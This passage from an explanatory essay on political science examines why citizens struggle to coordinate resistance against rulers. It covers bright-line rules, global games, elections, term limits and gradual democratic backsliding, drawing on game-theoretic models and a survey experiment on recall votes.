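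Holding more meetings may not solve the problem either. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the same game, shows that the result also holds for more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Dissidents who meet in small overlapping circles are in much the same position.

It does help if both citizens hear from the same source. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs the two players symmetrically, and finds that they can coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough. In the example with the prison sentence, suppose the mediator sends both citizens the same bulletin, and each copy has a 10% chance of getting lost. If A receives his copy, he can be 90% sure that B received hers. That is well above the two in three he needs, so one unreliable bulletin helps them more than 20 private confirmations would.

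Some philosophers doubt that we can learn much about real people from the puzzle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Lewis made common knowledge part of his definition of a convention in 1969, and many accounts of social norms have followed him. But Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that the models predict failure in situations where it would be rational to coordinate, because they implicitly assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge. *contra common knowledge*, a post on the Alignment Forum, goes further and argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and matters less than people think. These objections count against the strict definition, which requires endless layers of knowledge about what others know. The citizens who received the bulletin didn't have common knowledge in that sense.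 Each only needed to be confident enough, given the penalty for acting alone, that the other had heard and would act.

### When the harm is a matter of degree

Rulers can often choose how much to take. Suppose a ruler takes the same amount from each of two citizens, who can get it back only if both resist, and each loses 3 by resisting. If the amount taken is more than 3, both know it exactly, and each knows that the other does, they might both resist or both put up with it, since either outcome is an equilibrium.

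The result can change if each citizen sees the amount with a small private error, a setup economists call a global game. According to Morris and Shin's *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), Carlsson and van Damme introduced the idea in 1993 and showed that a little of this noise can leave only one outcome. The argument needs extreme cases to start from. Here, we assume that nobody would resist a loss below 3, and that anybody would resist a loss above 20, even alone, because it would leave them with nothing to live on.

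A citizen who estimates the loss at barely more than 3 would resist only if she were almost certain that the other citizen would too. But his estimate is about as likely to be below hers as above it, and if it is below 3, he will stay at home. So she stays at home too. Knowing this, someone with a slightly higher estimate can't count on the other citizen either, and also stays at home. The same reasoning applies to each higher estimate until it reaches 6, when an even chance of recovering 6 is worth the 3 she gives up by resisting.

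The same reasoning works downwards from 20. Someone with an estimate just below 20 thinks there is at least an even chance that the other's estimate is higher and that he will fight, so she fights too. This argument also stops at 6, so the citizens resist losses above 6 and accept losses below it. In general, when people have slightly noisy private information, they act together only if acting is the better choice for someone who thinks the other is as likely to act as not.

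In a larger group, a person on the borderline treats every possible turnout as equally likely. For the ten people who each stood to lose 6, anywhere from none to all of the nine others might join, so the chance of all nine joining is one in ten. They needed one in six, so they would give up the 6. They would resist together only if they stood to lose more than 10 each.

So a very large abuse can provoke resistance even if no bright line forbids it. People facing a moderate abuse lose the most from the lack of a line. In the example with two citizens, any loss between 3 and 6 is worth resisting together, but the citizens don't resist it.

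Global games also help explain why a breach has to be a yes-or-no matter. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* shows that the result holds whenever people cannot perfectly tell apart cases that lie very close together, whatever the exact form of the noise. The argument went from a harmless loss of 3 to a serious loss of 6 through a series of cases, each too close to the next for anyone to tell them apart. "No third term" has no such series, because there is nothing between a second inauguration and a third. The argument for staying at home therefore doesn't apply, and joint resistance becomes possible again, though not certain, because each person may still expect the others to do nothing.

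According to *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, experiments strongly support the global-games prediction. Applying the theory to a particular country is harder. One criticism Morris and Shin list is that the results depend on how precise private signals are compared with public ones, and we may not know what these signals are in real life.

### What a public signal changes

If an office that everybody trusts publishes the exact amount the ruler has taken, each citizen knows what the other knows. Any loss between 3 and 20 can then once again lead to either resistance or submission, so the citizens can pick a line and defend it. Morris and Shin describe the same effect in financial markets, where prices serve as public information and bring back multiple equilibria.

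A public line can leave people better or worse off than having no line at all, depending on where it falls. Suppose that people with only their private impressions to go on would resist a ruler who took more than 6 units. If they come to expect resistance at 4, the ruler can no longer take 5, which they would have put up with before. If they come to expect it only at 10, he can safely take 9, which they would have resisted before.

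A threshold can also exist without people knowing where it is. Suppose ten neighbours must raise 100 between them for a flood wall, and each will lose 15 if the river gets in. If they know that 100 is enough, they can each pay 10, and nobody gains by holding back, because that would save 10 and lose 15. Now suppose they know only that the wall will cost between 50 and 150, with every figure equally likely. The average is still 100, but each unit that someone contributes now reduces the chance of a flood by at most one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to that person and costs 1. Each neighbour therefore does best to pay nothing, so the wall isn't built and the river gets in.

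Uncertainty about the threshold has turned a coordination problem into a free-rider problem. Citizens may face the same difficulty if they believe a ruler will become impossible to remove at some point but don't know when, because each act of resistance would reduce the risk only slightly. The comparison is imperfect, since a river floods at the same height whatever the neighbours expect of one another, while a limit on a ruler has no force unless people expect each other to defend it.

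### Elections

An election turns millions of private opinions into a few numbers that the whole country hears on the same night. In *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013) use this to explain why incumbents give up office when they lose. They note that earlier models by Przeworski and Fearon also depended on people settling on one of several equilibria, but left that step implicit.

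In Little and colleagues' model, the vote is only a nonbinding public signal of the incumbent's popularity, distorted by chance and possibly by fraud. After seeing the result, the incumbent decides whether to leave. If she stays, the citizens decide whether to protest. She would rather leave than face a large enough crowd. Each citizen weighs how much he dislikes her against the burden of protesting. Part of that burden is fixed, such as lost wages, and part falls as the crowd grows. Little and colleagues mention reports that Syrian snipers had orders to shoot ten people at each protest, which made larger protests less dangerous to join.

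An electoral rule can gain force by giving citizens a shared expectation of when others will protest. Suppose protesting does 5 units of harm to someone who goes alone but only 1 if everybody goes, and most citizens would accept about 3 to register their dislike of the incumbent. They will protest if they expect a crowd and stay at home if they don't. Under the rule, everyone expects a crowd if a president with less than 50% of the vote refuses to leave, and nobody expects one if she has won more. A president who loses therefore expects protests if she stays, so she leaves at once and no protest is needed.

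The official election result can't change how many people protest if half the citizens would protest whatever they expected others to do and the other half adore the leader. Little and colleagues find that citizens can enforce electoral rules by coordinating protests around the result only if elections are informative and society isn't too polarised.

When these conditions are not met, an incumbent may still leave office if the result is bad enough to show how unpopular she is. But that result may be far from 50%, and she will often wait to see how many people protest. Little and colleagues contrast George H. W. Bush and Nicolas Sarkozy, who lost and left voluntarily, with Slobodan Milošević and Eduard Shevardnadze, who left under pressure from protesters after fraudulent elections that they or their parties had supposedly won. In an extension of the model, public reports of heavy fraud,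 such as those from foreign monitors, lead more citizens to protest.

Little and colleagues built the model with such cases in mind, so the fact that it fits them is weak evidence for it. They also point out that few people may be involved. The highest estimates put turnout at the Russian protests of 2011–12 at about 300,000, less than 1% of the population. The expectations of the small minority who might plausibly protest may be what matters.

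### Term limits

A limit on presidential terms meets the conditions about as well as any rule can. It sets the number of terms and the date of departure years in advance, and the whole country can see whether the president has left on that date. It also protects ambitious ministers and governors in the president's own party, whose help he needs to stay and who can succeed him only if he goes.

A president who wants to keep power therefore has good reason to look for a legal way around a term limit rather than openly break it. By 2008, Vladimir Putin had served the two consecutive terms that Russia's constitution allowed. He became prime minister while an ally, Dmitry Medvedev, served as president, and he returned to the presidency in 2012. In Bolivia, voters refused in a 2016 referendum to let Evo Morales run again. The next year, the constitutional court ruled that the term limit violated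 his human rights, and he ran in 2019.

In both countries, opponents had to argue that a legal procedure amounted to a transgression, and a supporter who disagreed could point to the constitution or the court. By contrast, nobody needs to explain what is wrong with a president who stays in office after his term ends. Morales did lose power in 2019, but only after protesters accused the government of rigging the vote count, an accusation still in dispute, and the police and army withdrew their support. These cases show that someone has to interpret even a limit with a number and a date in it, and that a ruler may control or persuade the interpreter. Two well-known cases are not enough to show how often such manoeuvres succeed.

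### Supporters who compare notes

A ruler may also be able to break his word to one person at a time. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) uses the model mentioned earlier, in which leaders recruit supporters by promising rewards to the captains who fight off challengers. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, and the captains don't communicate. If he cheats one, that captain stops fighting for him, but the others don't find out.

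An example with invented numbers shows why the leader is tempted to cheat a captain. Suppose he collects 100 a year, discounts future income at 5% a year, and faces a challenger every five years on average. He pays each of his ten captains 3.8 a year. Every challenger also has ten captains, so the leader wins half his battles. Under Myerson's formulas, with a moderate advantage to the larger force, his position is worth about 413 if he keeps paying everyone. If he quietly stops paying one captain, he saves 3.8 a year and his chance of winning a battle falls only to about 46%. His position is then worth about 417, so he gains by cheating.

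Myerson's remedy is to bring the captains together in a court, where they all learn if the leader has failed to reward any one of them. He suggests that even a courtier's absence can alert the others that something is wrong. If one captain's complaint destroys the trust of all ten, a leader who cheats can keep the whole 100 a year, but only until the next challenger arrives. Cheating is then worth 400 to him, less than the 413 he gets by paying everyone. He keeps his word because everyone whose help he needs will hear about a wrong that would otherwise have stayed private.

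Each captain always knew whether he had been paid. The court lets others know too, but it doesn't make the rule any clearer. A parliament, a cabinet or a party congress might let its members know in the same way, but this wouldn't help a peasant cheated by the same leader, because he has no seat there.

### Officials with an unlawful order

The first people to learn of a transgression are often the officials the ruler has ordered to carry it out. In Dragu and Polborn's model in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013), a ruler chooses a legal or illegal policy, and a large number of administrators, such as soldiers and police officers, decide how hard to work on it.

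Each official has to consider that she may be prosecuted after the ruler falls. Greece put members of the military and police on trial within two years of its return to democracy in 1974. Courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after their dictatorships ended. An official can't know whether she will be prosecuted, but it partly depends on what her colleagues do now. If they all work hard at repression, the ruler will probably survive and protect them. If they stall, he is more likely to lose power.

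Suppose carrying out the order is worth 2 to an officer in pay and promotion, and a later conviction would mean a loss of 10. If her colleagues obey, she puts the chance of conviction at 10%, an expected loss of 1, so she obeys too. If her colleagues hold back, she puts it at 40%, an expected loss of 4, so she also holds back. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the officers can reach the better one, where they all hold back, without any sympathy for the victims. Dragu and Polborn make no assumption about whether officials like the illegal policy.

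A ruler who expects his officials to drag their feet on an illegal policy may settle for a legal one that they will carry out energetically. Dragu and Polborn argue that a widely known ban, for example on torture or summary killing, can help create this expectation. When officials all know about the ban, and know that the others do too, they have a reason to expect one another to hold back. Dragu and Polborn also point out that a ruler can't move a limit set by fundamental human rights law by changing his own country's statutes, which makes it harder for him to make the breach lawful.

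The ban isn't enough on its own, because nothing in the model stops officials from obeying if they see no chance of punishment after the ruler falls. Dragu and Polborn conclude that sanctions are necessary but don't fully explain how far a ruler respects the law, since officials facing the same prospect of punishment may either obey or refuse. The model also assumes that all officers have the same ruler, are bound by the same law and receive the same order at the same moment. A ruler who can choose which unit to send, and keep the others from finding out, can get an order obeyed more easily.

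### Drawing a line on purpose

People can create lines deliberately, as they did when they chose 50% of the vote and two terms in office. But writing a rule down is easier than getting people to coordinate around it. Hadfield and Weingast describe two decades of largely failed efforts to build the rule of law in poor and post-communist countries, often by introducing new laws and courts. They suspect that many of these projects failed because they neglected the beliefs people already shared. A new court helps citizens coordinate only once they expect each other to follow its rulings.

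Even a line that people believe in has drawbacks. A ruler who knows exactly where resistance begins can go right up to that point, as in the example with the published figures. A bright line also forbids some harmless acts, because a rule simple enough for everyone to apply can't allow for many circumstances. If citizens make an exception for a popular president in an emergency, they give each other reason to doubt that they will defend the limit next time. Gowder describes a similar problem for people who want to rely on one another to enforce the law. They can't abandon it whenever it is inconvenient, so they may end up upholding particular laws they dislike.

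A ruler can also attack whoever announces that he has crossed the line. Most citizens never see a transgression themselves and depend on journalists, auditors or courts to tell them about it. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* notes that leaders in more than a dozen countries, from Brazil to Myanmar, have used the term "fake news", and that politicians now use it to dismiss true but damaging stories. In a model by Li, Raiha and Shotts (2022), voters ignore a media outlet's warnings if they expect it to raise false alarms, and a would-be autocrat can then win re-election through propaganda.

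A watchdog might try to protect its reputation by speaking out only when the evidence is very strong. This can backfire in a model by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo, which Steimer (2026) describes in *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*. Some acts in the model are clearly innocent, some subvert democracy, and some are harmless but look suspicious. Luo's example of a suspicious act is Donald Trump's wish to add himself to Mount Rushmore. Citizens in the model can't tell whether a watchdog is fair or biased against the leader.

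The table shows an invented case in which citizens think a suspicious act has a 10% chance of being a real power grab. The last two columns give the chance that the act is a power grab once the watchdog has criticised it. A hostile watchdog criticises every suspicious act.

| Standard of a fair watchdog | Criticises real power grabs | Criticises harmless acts | Chance of a real power grab, if everyone trusts the watchdog | Chance of a real power grab, if 5% of watchdogs are hostile |
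|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 20% | 31% | 27% |
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 74% | 46% |
| Very strict | 10% | 0.1% | 92% | 24% |

If everyone trusts the watchdog, higher standards make its criticism more convincing. If citizens have even a small doubt about its motives, higher standards help only up to a point, because a very strict watchdog speaks so rarely that any criticism citizens hear has an 83% chance of coming from a hostile one. Gulotty and Luo call this the fake news effect. A citizen who would act only on a probability above 40% would listen to the strict watchdog but ignore both the more lenient one and the very strict one.

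Thaksin Shinawatra, who became Thailand's prime minister in 2001, benefited from this kind of doubt. The country's new anti-corruption commission had accused him of concealing assets. He called it an honest mistake, his lawyers accused the commission of bias, and the Constitutional Court cleared him by eight votes to seven.

Gulotty and Luo also find an equilibrium in which oversight works, even though citizens have the same doubts about the watchdog. In this equilibrium, citizens remove any leader the watchdog criticises, so leaders avoid acts that people could mistake for a power grab. Because the only acts that still look like power grabs are real ones, citizens have good reason to believe criticism, whoever makes it.

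Leaders who stay within a clear line give up some acts that would have harmed nobody. Li and colleagues identify a further problem, which arises when a media outlet is too reliable for voters to ignore but makes enough mistakes that competent leaders fear a false accusation. Accountability for policy then breaks down, and voters choose between leaders based only on what the outlet reports.

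## Why can a ruler take in small steps what would be resisted in one?

In the laboratory games, the ruler had to take 6 or nothing, but most real rulers can take a little at a time. Suppose a ruler's power now stands at 28 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten people can stop him from gaining more, but only if at least six act at once. Each has a limit that the others don't know. The most easily alarmed person tolerates power up to 32, the next up to 36, and so on in steps of 4 up to the most patient, who tolerates 68.

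If the ruler jumps from 28 to 70, he passes all ten people's limits on the same day. Each person can guess that a change this large has alarmed the others too, and they need only six of the ten to resist.

Now suppose he moves up 4 at a time. The first step alarms nobody, and each later step alarms one more person. The table shows two versions. In one, people protest as soon as the ruler passes their limit, and he removes each lone protester. In the other, they keep quiet until others are ready to join them.

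| Power rises to | Limit just passed | People left, if each protests alone | People silently alarmed, if all wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | none | 10 | 0 |
| 36 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| 40 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| 44 | 40 | 7 | 3 |
| 48 | 44 | 6 | 4 |
| 52 | 48 | 5 | 5 |
| 56 | 52 | 4 | 6 |

If they protest one by one, only five people remain by the time the ruler reaches 52. Six can no longer act together, so he can safely go on to 70 at any pace.

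If they wait, six of them think he has gone too far once he reaches 56. Six are enough to stop him, but none of them knows that five others agree. The person whose limit was 52 doesn't know whether she is the first or the sixth to reach her limit. The person whose limit was 32 has watched everyone else stay silent through five more steps and may well have concluded that they approve.

With a public line at 52, the people with lower limits would know to wait until the ruler's power passed it. All six would then have a reason to act and to expect the others to act. Only three people have limits as low as 40, so a line there would come too early unless others were willing to defend it before the ruler's power reached their own limits. With a line at 64, nine people would act, but the ruler would have taken more power by then.

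In this example, each person compares the ruler's total power with a fixed limit and would object to 70 however he got there, so the ruler hasn't fooled anyone. Small steps work here because they spread the objections out over time. They can also work for reasons unrelated to coordination.

### No step stands out

People often call this method salami tactics, because the ruler takes one thin slice after another until nothing is left. Schelling's reasoning about concessions explains why it is hard to stop. In his example, a negotiator could hold at 50 per cent because 50 stood out from the numbers around it. Someone who wants to stop the ruler at 44 can't give that reason, because 44 is hardly different from 40 or 48.

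This game resembles Weingast's, except that the ruler chooses the size of each step and more than two people must decide whether to resist. Once enough of them are alarmed, resisting together and acquiescing together can again both be equilibria, but to resist together they must also choose the same step to resist. If nothing distinguishes one step from the next, each person can reasonably expect the others to wait, and the ruler takes another step.

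Hungary is a common example. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding* describes how Viktor Orbán's government, after winning two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, passed a series of constitutional and ordinary laws that weakened the courts, restricted the press and limited civil society. It later used the Covid pandemic to extend its emergency powers. Political scientists call this executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on their own power, usually by legal means. It is one kind of democratic backsliding, the gradual removal of the constraints that keep elected leaders accountable.

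Bermeo observes in *On Democratic Backsliding* that democracy is particularly hard to defend when a situation is "fluid and ill-defined". According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the politicians, judges, journalists and civic groups who try to defend democracy are prepared for violent takeovers and visible transgressions, but they disagree about how to interpret seemingly legal steps and how to respond to them.

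*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman 2021) draws on sixteen cases in Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States. It lists incremental abuses as one of three causes of backsliding, because they "divide and disorient oppositions". Since backsliding took place in all sixteen cases, they cannot show how often rulers try small steps and fail. Division and disorientation may also be different problems. A divided opposition fits the coordination account well, but members of a disoriented one may not know what the leader is trying to do.

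### The step may be innocent

A government that replaces many judges may be getting rid of bad ones, or it may want courts that will not stop it later. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) builds a model around this uncertainty. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents the model as a game between an elected leader and an electorate that decides as if it were one person.

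The leader is either an ideologue, who wants new powers only to carry out his policies, or a closet autocrat, who also wants power for its own sake. Only he knows which he is. He proposes a reform of any size between 0 and 1, and its size determines how far he can later move policy. The voters see the reform and decide whether to keep him. If they remove him, a challenger takes over and leaves policy at 0.

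Suppose voters want policy to move to 0.3, but the leader will push it as far as the reform allows, whether he is an ideologue or an autocrat. In the model, the voters' loss is the square of the distance between the policy they want and the one they get. Under an autocrat, they also lose the square of the reform's size. If they replace the leader, they lose 0.3², or 0.09. If they accept a reform of 0.5, they lose 0.04 under an ideologue and 0.29 under an autocrat. If there is a 20% chance that the leader is an autocrat, their average loss from accepting is also 0.09, so 0.5 is the largest reform they will accept.

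More generally, with these payoffs voters accept any reform up to 2*b*/(1 + *a*), where *b* is the policy change they want and *a* is the chance that the leader is an autocrat. They would accept up to 0.6 from a known ideologue but only 0.3 from a known autocrat. An autocrat they can't identify can therefore ask for 0.5, as an ideologue would, and stay in office. Although the voters dislike autocracy throughout, one time in five they find they have kept an autocrat.

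In the model in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (Nalepa 2020), backsliding is gradual because the autocrat has a reason to wait. He spends his first term on policies that an ideologue might also pursue. These policies determine how much he can do in a second term, when he may openly grab power.

Nalepa applies the model to Poland, where the Law and Justice party took office in 2015. Judges there had largely escaped vetting for ties to the communist regime. Earlier liberal governments were reluctant to extend vetting to them, and the Constitutional Tribunal struck down vetting laws. The new government described its changes to the courts, including putting sympathisers on the Tribunal, as finishing the removal of communists. When protesters chanted "Constitution" at President Andrzej Duda in 2018, he replied that some Supreme Court judges had sentenced members of the opposition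 under martial law, which a sincere anti-communist might also have said.

In Nalepa's survey data, some people who strongly supported the rule of law also approved of the party, particularly those who saw the court reforms as part of removing communists. This fits the model, though some people may have accepted the party's explanation because they already supported the party.

In this model, a step's size matters less than whether an honest leader might also take it, so people may accept a large reform with a good excuse and resist a small one that only an autocrat would want. In an experiment around Poland's 2019 elections, reported in *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability*, Chiopris and Nalepa (2024) found that people with less experience of democracy were more likely to re-elect leaders who made sweeping changes when the leaders' intentions were unclear.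 Uncertainty about intentions may therefore help a ruler who moves fast as well as one who moves slowly.

### Each step makes removal harder

Voters may also understand exactly what a leader is doing and let him do it. *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) models a leader who faces a new challenger each term and an electorate that again acts as one person. In any term he can tilt future elections in his favour. Each tilt makes him more likely to keep office when the voters want him out, and the advantages accumulate. If each tilt removes a fifth of the voters' remaining chance of getting rid of him, that chance falls from 100% to 80% after one tilt, 64% after two and about 11% after ten.

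A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why voters might accept this. Suppose the voters want policy at 0 and the leader's policy is at 0.4. Some challengers want what the voters want, but others are extremists on the opposite side, at −1. The voters' loss is again the square of the distance between the policy and what they want, so they lose 0.16 a term under the leader and would lose 1 under an extremist.

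When the challenger is an extremist, the voters gain 0.84 this term by keeping the leader, but they also accept a tilt that makes him harder to remove when a good challenger runs. If 30% of challengers are good and the tilt lowers the chance of removing him by 20 percentage points, the voters lose an average of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.01, in each later term. They are unlikely to give up 0.84 now to avoid that loss. They face much the same choice next term, and he tilts the elections again.

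The calculation changes if the leader's policy is at 0.9 and 80% of challengers are good. Voters now gain only 0.19 by keeping him instead of an extremist, while the tilt leaves them about 0.13 worse off in each later term. If they care about even the next few terms, they will vote him out. But he may still tilt the elections, because he expects to lose an honest one whatever he does.

Luo and Przeworski find that backsliding occurs both when voters like the leader enough to consent to it and when they oppose him so firmly that he can survive only by cheating. Democracy lasts when the alternatives to him are neither very attractive nor very unattractive. Even then, voters must let a more appealing leader gain some security in office, or he would have too little reason not to cheat.

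Granting a leader more authority can also make later refusals less effective. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by William Howell and colleagues in which a leader asks for more authority and a court or legislature can block him. The court or legislature usually disagrees with his policies but would want him to have the extra authority in an emergency, so it may grant his first request. If it blocks the next one, he keeps the authority it already granted.

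A dictator's allies have a similar problem, although they can threaten him with force. In Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, a dictator uses his position to gain power at the expense of his ruling coalition, whose members may try to deter him by threatening a coup. The result can be a contested dictatorship, where the threat still restrains him, or an established one, where he has become too strong for it to work.

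Boix and Svolik (2009) add that regular meetings of a council or legislature can help allies share power with a dictator by making his actions easier to see. This works only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. If the balance of power in the coalition shifts markedly, the dictator abandons these institutions. Allies who let many small gains pass may therefore lose both the ability to threaten rebellion and the meetings where they could have discussed those gains.

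### Each step changes what people expect

A leader may even become more popular by attacking a democratic norm and then backing down partway. Grillo and Prato, in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, assume that people judge a leader partly by what he does and partly by how it compares with what they expected. In their model, a leader chooses whether to respect a norm or challenge it. If he challenges it, people form an expectation of how far he will go. He then either goes all the way or retreats partway, and people decide whether to support him.

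Suppose fully breaking a norm counts as a breach of 1, and a partial retreat still leaves a breach of 0.3. About 29% of leaders who challenge the norm then retreat, so once a leader challenges it, people expect a breach of about 0.8 on average. If he retreats, someone with no strong view of his policies still loses 0.3 from the remaining breach, but this is 0.5 better than she expected. If her relief counts as much as the loss, she ends up 0.2 more favourable to him than if he had never challenged the norm.

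The next table shows how the whole population would react under Grillo and Prato's formulas if 80% of citizens opposed any breach.

| What the leader does | Support if people judge only the result | Support if relief and disappointment also count |
|---|---|---|
| Respects the norm | 50% | 50% |
| Challenges it, then retreats partway | 43% | 58% |
| Challenges it and goes all the way | 35% | 34% |

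If people judged only the result, a leader would lose support by challenging the norm. When they also feel relief that he did not go further, a partial breach is his most popular choice. If he cares enough about popularity, he may choose it even if he would otherwise prefer to respect the norm. This works only if people are unsure what he wants. If they knew he would retreat, they would feel no relief when he did. Grillo and Prato therefore expect this behaviour from leaders who are not bound by a party programme.

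They illustrate the pattern with Boris Johnson's five-week suspension of the British Parliament in 2019, which 46% of the public opposed and 30% supported. His net approval fell from −7% in late July to −18% in mid-September. On 24 September the Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful, and he said he would respect the ruling. By the end of October his net approval had risen to +2%, but he also reached a new Brexit agreement that month, which may explain much of the recovery.

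In another of their cases, Poland's governing party let a near-total ban on abortion advance in 2016, then dropped it after mass protests. Its support fell from about 40% to 35%, then recovered to 38%. The retreat helped, but it did not leave the party more popular than before.

Grillo and Prato model a single challenge. A ruler could repeat it from each new position, advancing and partly retreating, as long as people still feared something worse. They distinguish their explanation from another possible one, that leaders take gradual steps to test how strongly the public will object. If that were the reason, backsliding should be rare among leaders who can learn what people think from social media and large amounts of data, and it should not depend on how unsure people are about the leader's aims.

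### Would small steps work against one person?

To see how the coordination account differs from the others, suppose there is only one person instead of ten. She can stop the ruler by herself and tolerates power up to 52. She stops him whether he jumps to 70 or climbs in steps of 4 and reaches 56, so moving slowly gains him no power that she would refuse him in a single step.

The other mechanisms can work even when the ruler faces only one person. In the models of Chiopris and colleagues and of Luo and Przeworski, one electorate decides everything, and the model of Howell and colleagues requires only one court or legislature. Grillo and Prato include many citizens with different political views, but each judges the leader independently, and none gains or loses from what the others decide.

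| Why the step passes | Who decides whether to resist | What would make resistance more likely |
|---|---|---|
| It does not stand out | Many people who need one another | A line they all recognise |
| It may be innocent | An electorate acting as one | Evidence of what the leader intends |
| Stopping it costs too much now | An electorate acting as one | A more acceptable alternative to the leader |
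| It is less bad than people feared | Many people who judge separately | Knowing beforehand how far the leader will go |

Rulers' success with gradual steps is therefore weak evidence for coordination theory, because a society without any coordination problem could also lose its limits on a ruler's power gradually. To tell the explanations apart, we need to know what people expected of one another, or run experiments that vary the size and order of the steps.

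Several mechanisms may operate at once. If a citizen cannot tell whether a court reform is honest, she has even less reason to expect others to protest against it. Jelnov and Senkov model both problems in *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*. A leader can introduce restrictions in response to a crisis, and neither the opposition nor the citizen knows his motives. If he is a would-be dictator, authoritarian rule begins unless both protest, so each must judge the leader and consider what the other will do.

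### When small steps should fail

Small steps are less likely to work if people consider where they lead. *Subversion by Stealth* (2019), a chapter of Przeworski's book *Crises of Democracy*, argues that opposition can be effective only if citizens anticipate the cumulative consequences. Suppose each person loses 3 by resisting, and the ruler takes 2 from each of them five times. Nobody would give up 3 to save 2, even if victory were certain. But if people foresee losing 10 in total, the first step is worth resisting.

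People who look ahead can even end up with a line that nobody announced. In the version of the ten-limits example where the ruler removes each lone protester, six people remain when he moves from 48 to 52, and he has passed the limit of only one of them. If the other five let him remove her, they can never stop him, and he will go on to 70, which is above all their limits. All six therefore have a reason to resist the move to 52, and a ruler who expects them to resist will stop at 48.

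To act on this reasoning, each of the six must know how many people remain and trust the other five to reach the same conclusion. Foresight gives them a reason to act early, but they still have to coordinate. Some voters may also foresee the outcome and not resist, like those in Luo and Przeworski's model, who can see where the tilts lead but accept them because the alternative is worse this term.

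A stated limit also hinders a ruler when he cannot cross it gradually, as with the end of a final term. A clear limit can also reveal a leader's intentions. In the model of Chiopris and colleagues, voters can sometimes set a limit on reform that an ideologue will respect and a closet autocrat will break. But an ideologue who respects the limit cannot give voters all the policy change they want.

A clear limit, such as a term limit, offers less protection if the ruler can first weaken the people who would defend it. By the time his last term ends, he may already control the court that interprets the limit and the police who would confront protesters. Small steps that break no clear limit can therefore make it safer for him to break one later.

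Finally, gradual steps should fail if early resisters survive. Suppose the ruler in the first example cannot remove the person who protests at 36. She remains in public view, and another person joins her at each step. When power reaches 56, the person whose limit is 52 can see five others protesting and knows she will be the sixth. Moving slowly hurts the ruler here because it gives his opponents time to find one another. Independent courts, secure jobs and a free press may help restrain him for this reason, even if none of them can stop him directly.

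How long resisters survive may also depend on their own tactics. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, a comparison of Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela, finds that moderate responses helped oppositions buy time until the next election, while irregular attempts to remove the leader contributed to the breakdown of democracy. Oppositions were especially likely to make such attempts after losing elections, so their existing weakness may explain part of the difference. In the example of the ten limits, the early protesters keep their places by waiting, but if they wait so quietly that nobody can count them, they are no better off than the six who never learned that they agreed.

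## Do small steps in fact draw less resistance?

In some of the models, a ruler has reasons to start gently, while in Grillo and Prato's he has a reason to start harshly and then ease off. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested both orders on American voters.

### Six transgressions in three orders

In January 2024, Yeung asked 4,234 adults to imagine a governor of their own state in 2026. The governor belonged to the respondent's party and shared their views on school funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. For independents, Yeung picked the governor's party at random. The governor then took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote in a recall election to remove him before the end of his term.

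Three groups read about the same six transgressions. Yeung had ranked them beforehand by asking another 1,568 people how much each would harm democracy. From mildest to most severe, they were:

1. barring election officials from taking money from non-partisan charities that help to run elections
2. supervising police investigations of politicians and their associates
3. banning rallies in the state capital by extremists of the other party
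4. ruling by executive order when the other party's legislators would not pass what he wanted
5. signing a redistricting plan that gave his party a few extra seats although it was falling in the polls
6. proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission, so that his party would have more control over elections

One group saw the actions in this rising order, and another saw them in reverse. A third saw them in an irregular order that began with rule by executive order. The fourth group read about a governor whose actions were merely controversial, such as vetoing a bill and delaying the state budget.

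In all three orders, respondents turned against the transgressing governor sooner than against the merely controversial one. Among people who had not yet voted for recall, the chance of doing so in any period was higher for the transgressing governor by 37% with the rising order, 43% with the irregular order and 81% with the falling order.

These figures are averages over the six periods, and most of the difference came early. When the most severe transgression came first, 52% of respondents voted for recall, compared with 30% when the mildest came first. After two actions, about 68% of the falling-order group had voted for recall at least once, compared with 46% of the rising-order group. By the sixth action the gap had closed. In each of the three orders, 18% to 19% of respondents never voted for recall, while 40% of those who read about the controversial governor never did.

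Starting small therefore gave the governor more time, but it didn't leave him with more loyal supporters at the end. If the answers had been real votes, the governor who began with his worst act would have narrowly lost the first recall, while the one who began with his mildest would have survived at least the first two and stayed in office at least six months longer.

In the experiment, those months gained the governor little, because nothing he did made the next recall vote less fair. A real governor could use them to change who runs the vote. The delay could then decide whether voters ever remove him, as in Luo and Przeworski's model.

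Yeung mentions two countries where voters reacted late. Polish voters re-elected President Duda in 2020, then voted the Law and Justice party out of government at the next parliamentary election, with record turnout. Turkish voters punished President Erdoğan's party in the Istanbul mayoral election of 2019 but didn't remove Erdoğan himself when they later had the chance. We can't tell from two countries whether an earlier reaction would have succeeded.

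### Order and pace

Before collecting the data, Yeung predicted that the rising order would serve the governor best. It served him better than the falling order, but not detectably better than the irregular one. People were 4.4% less likely to vote for recall in a given period with the rising order than with the irregular one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

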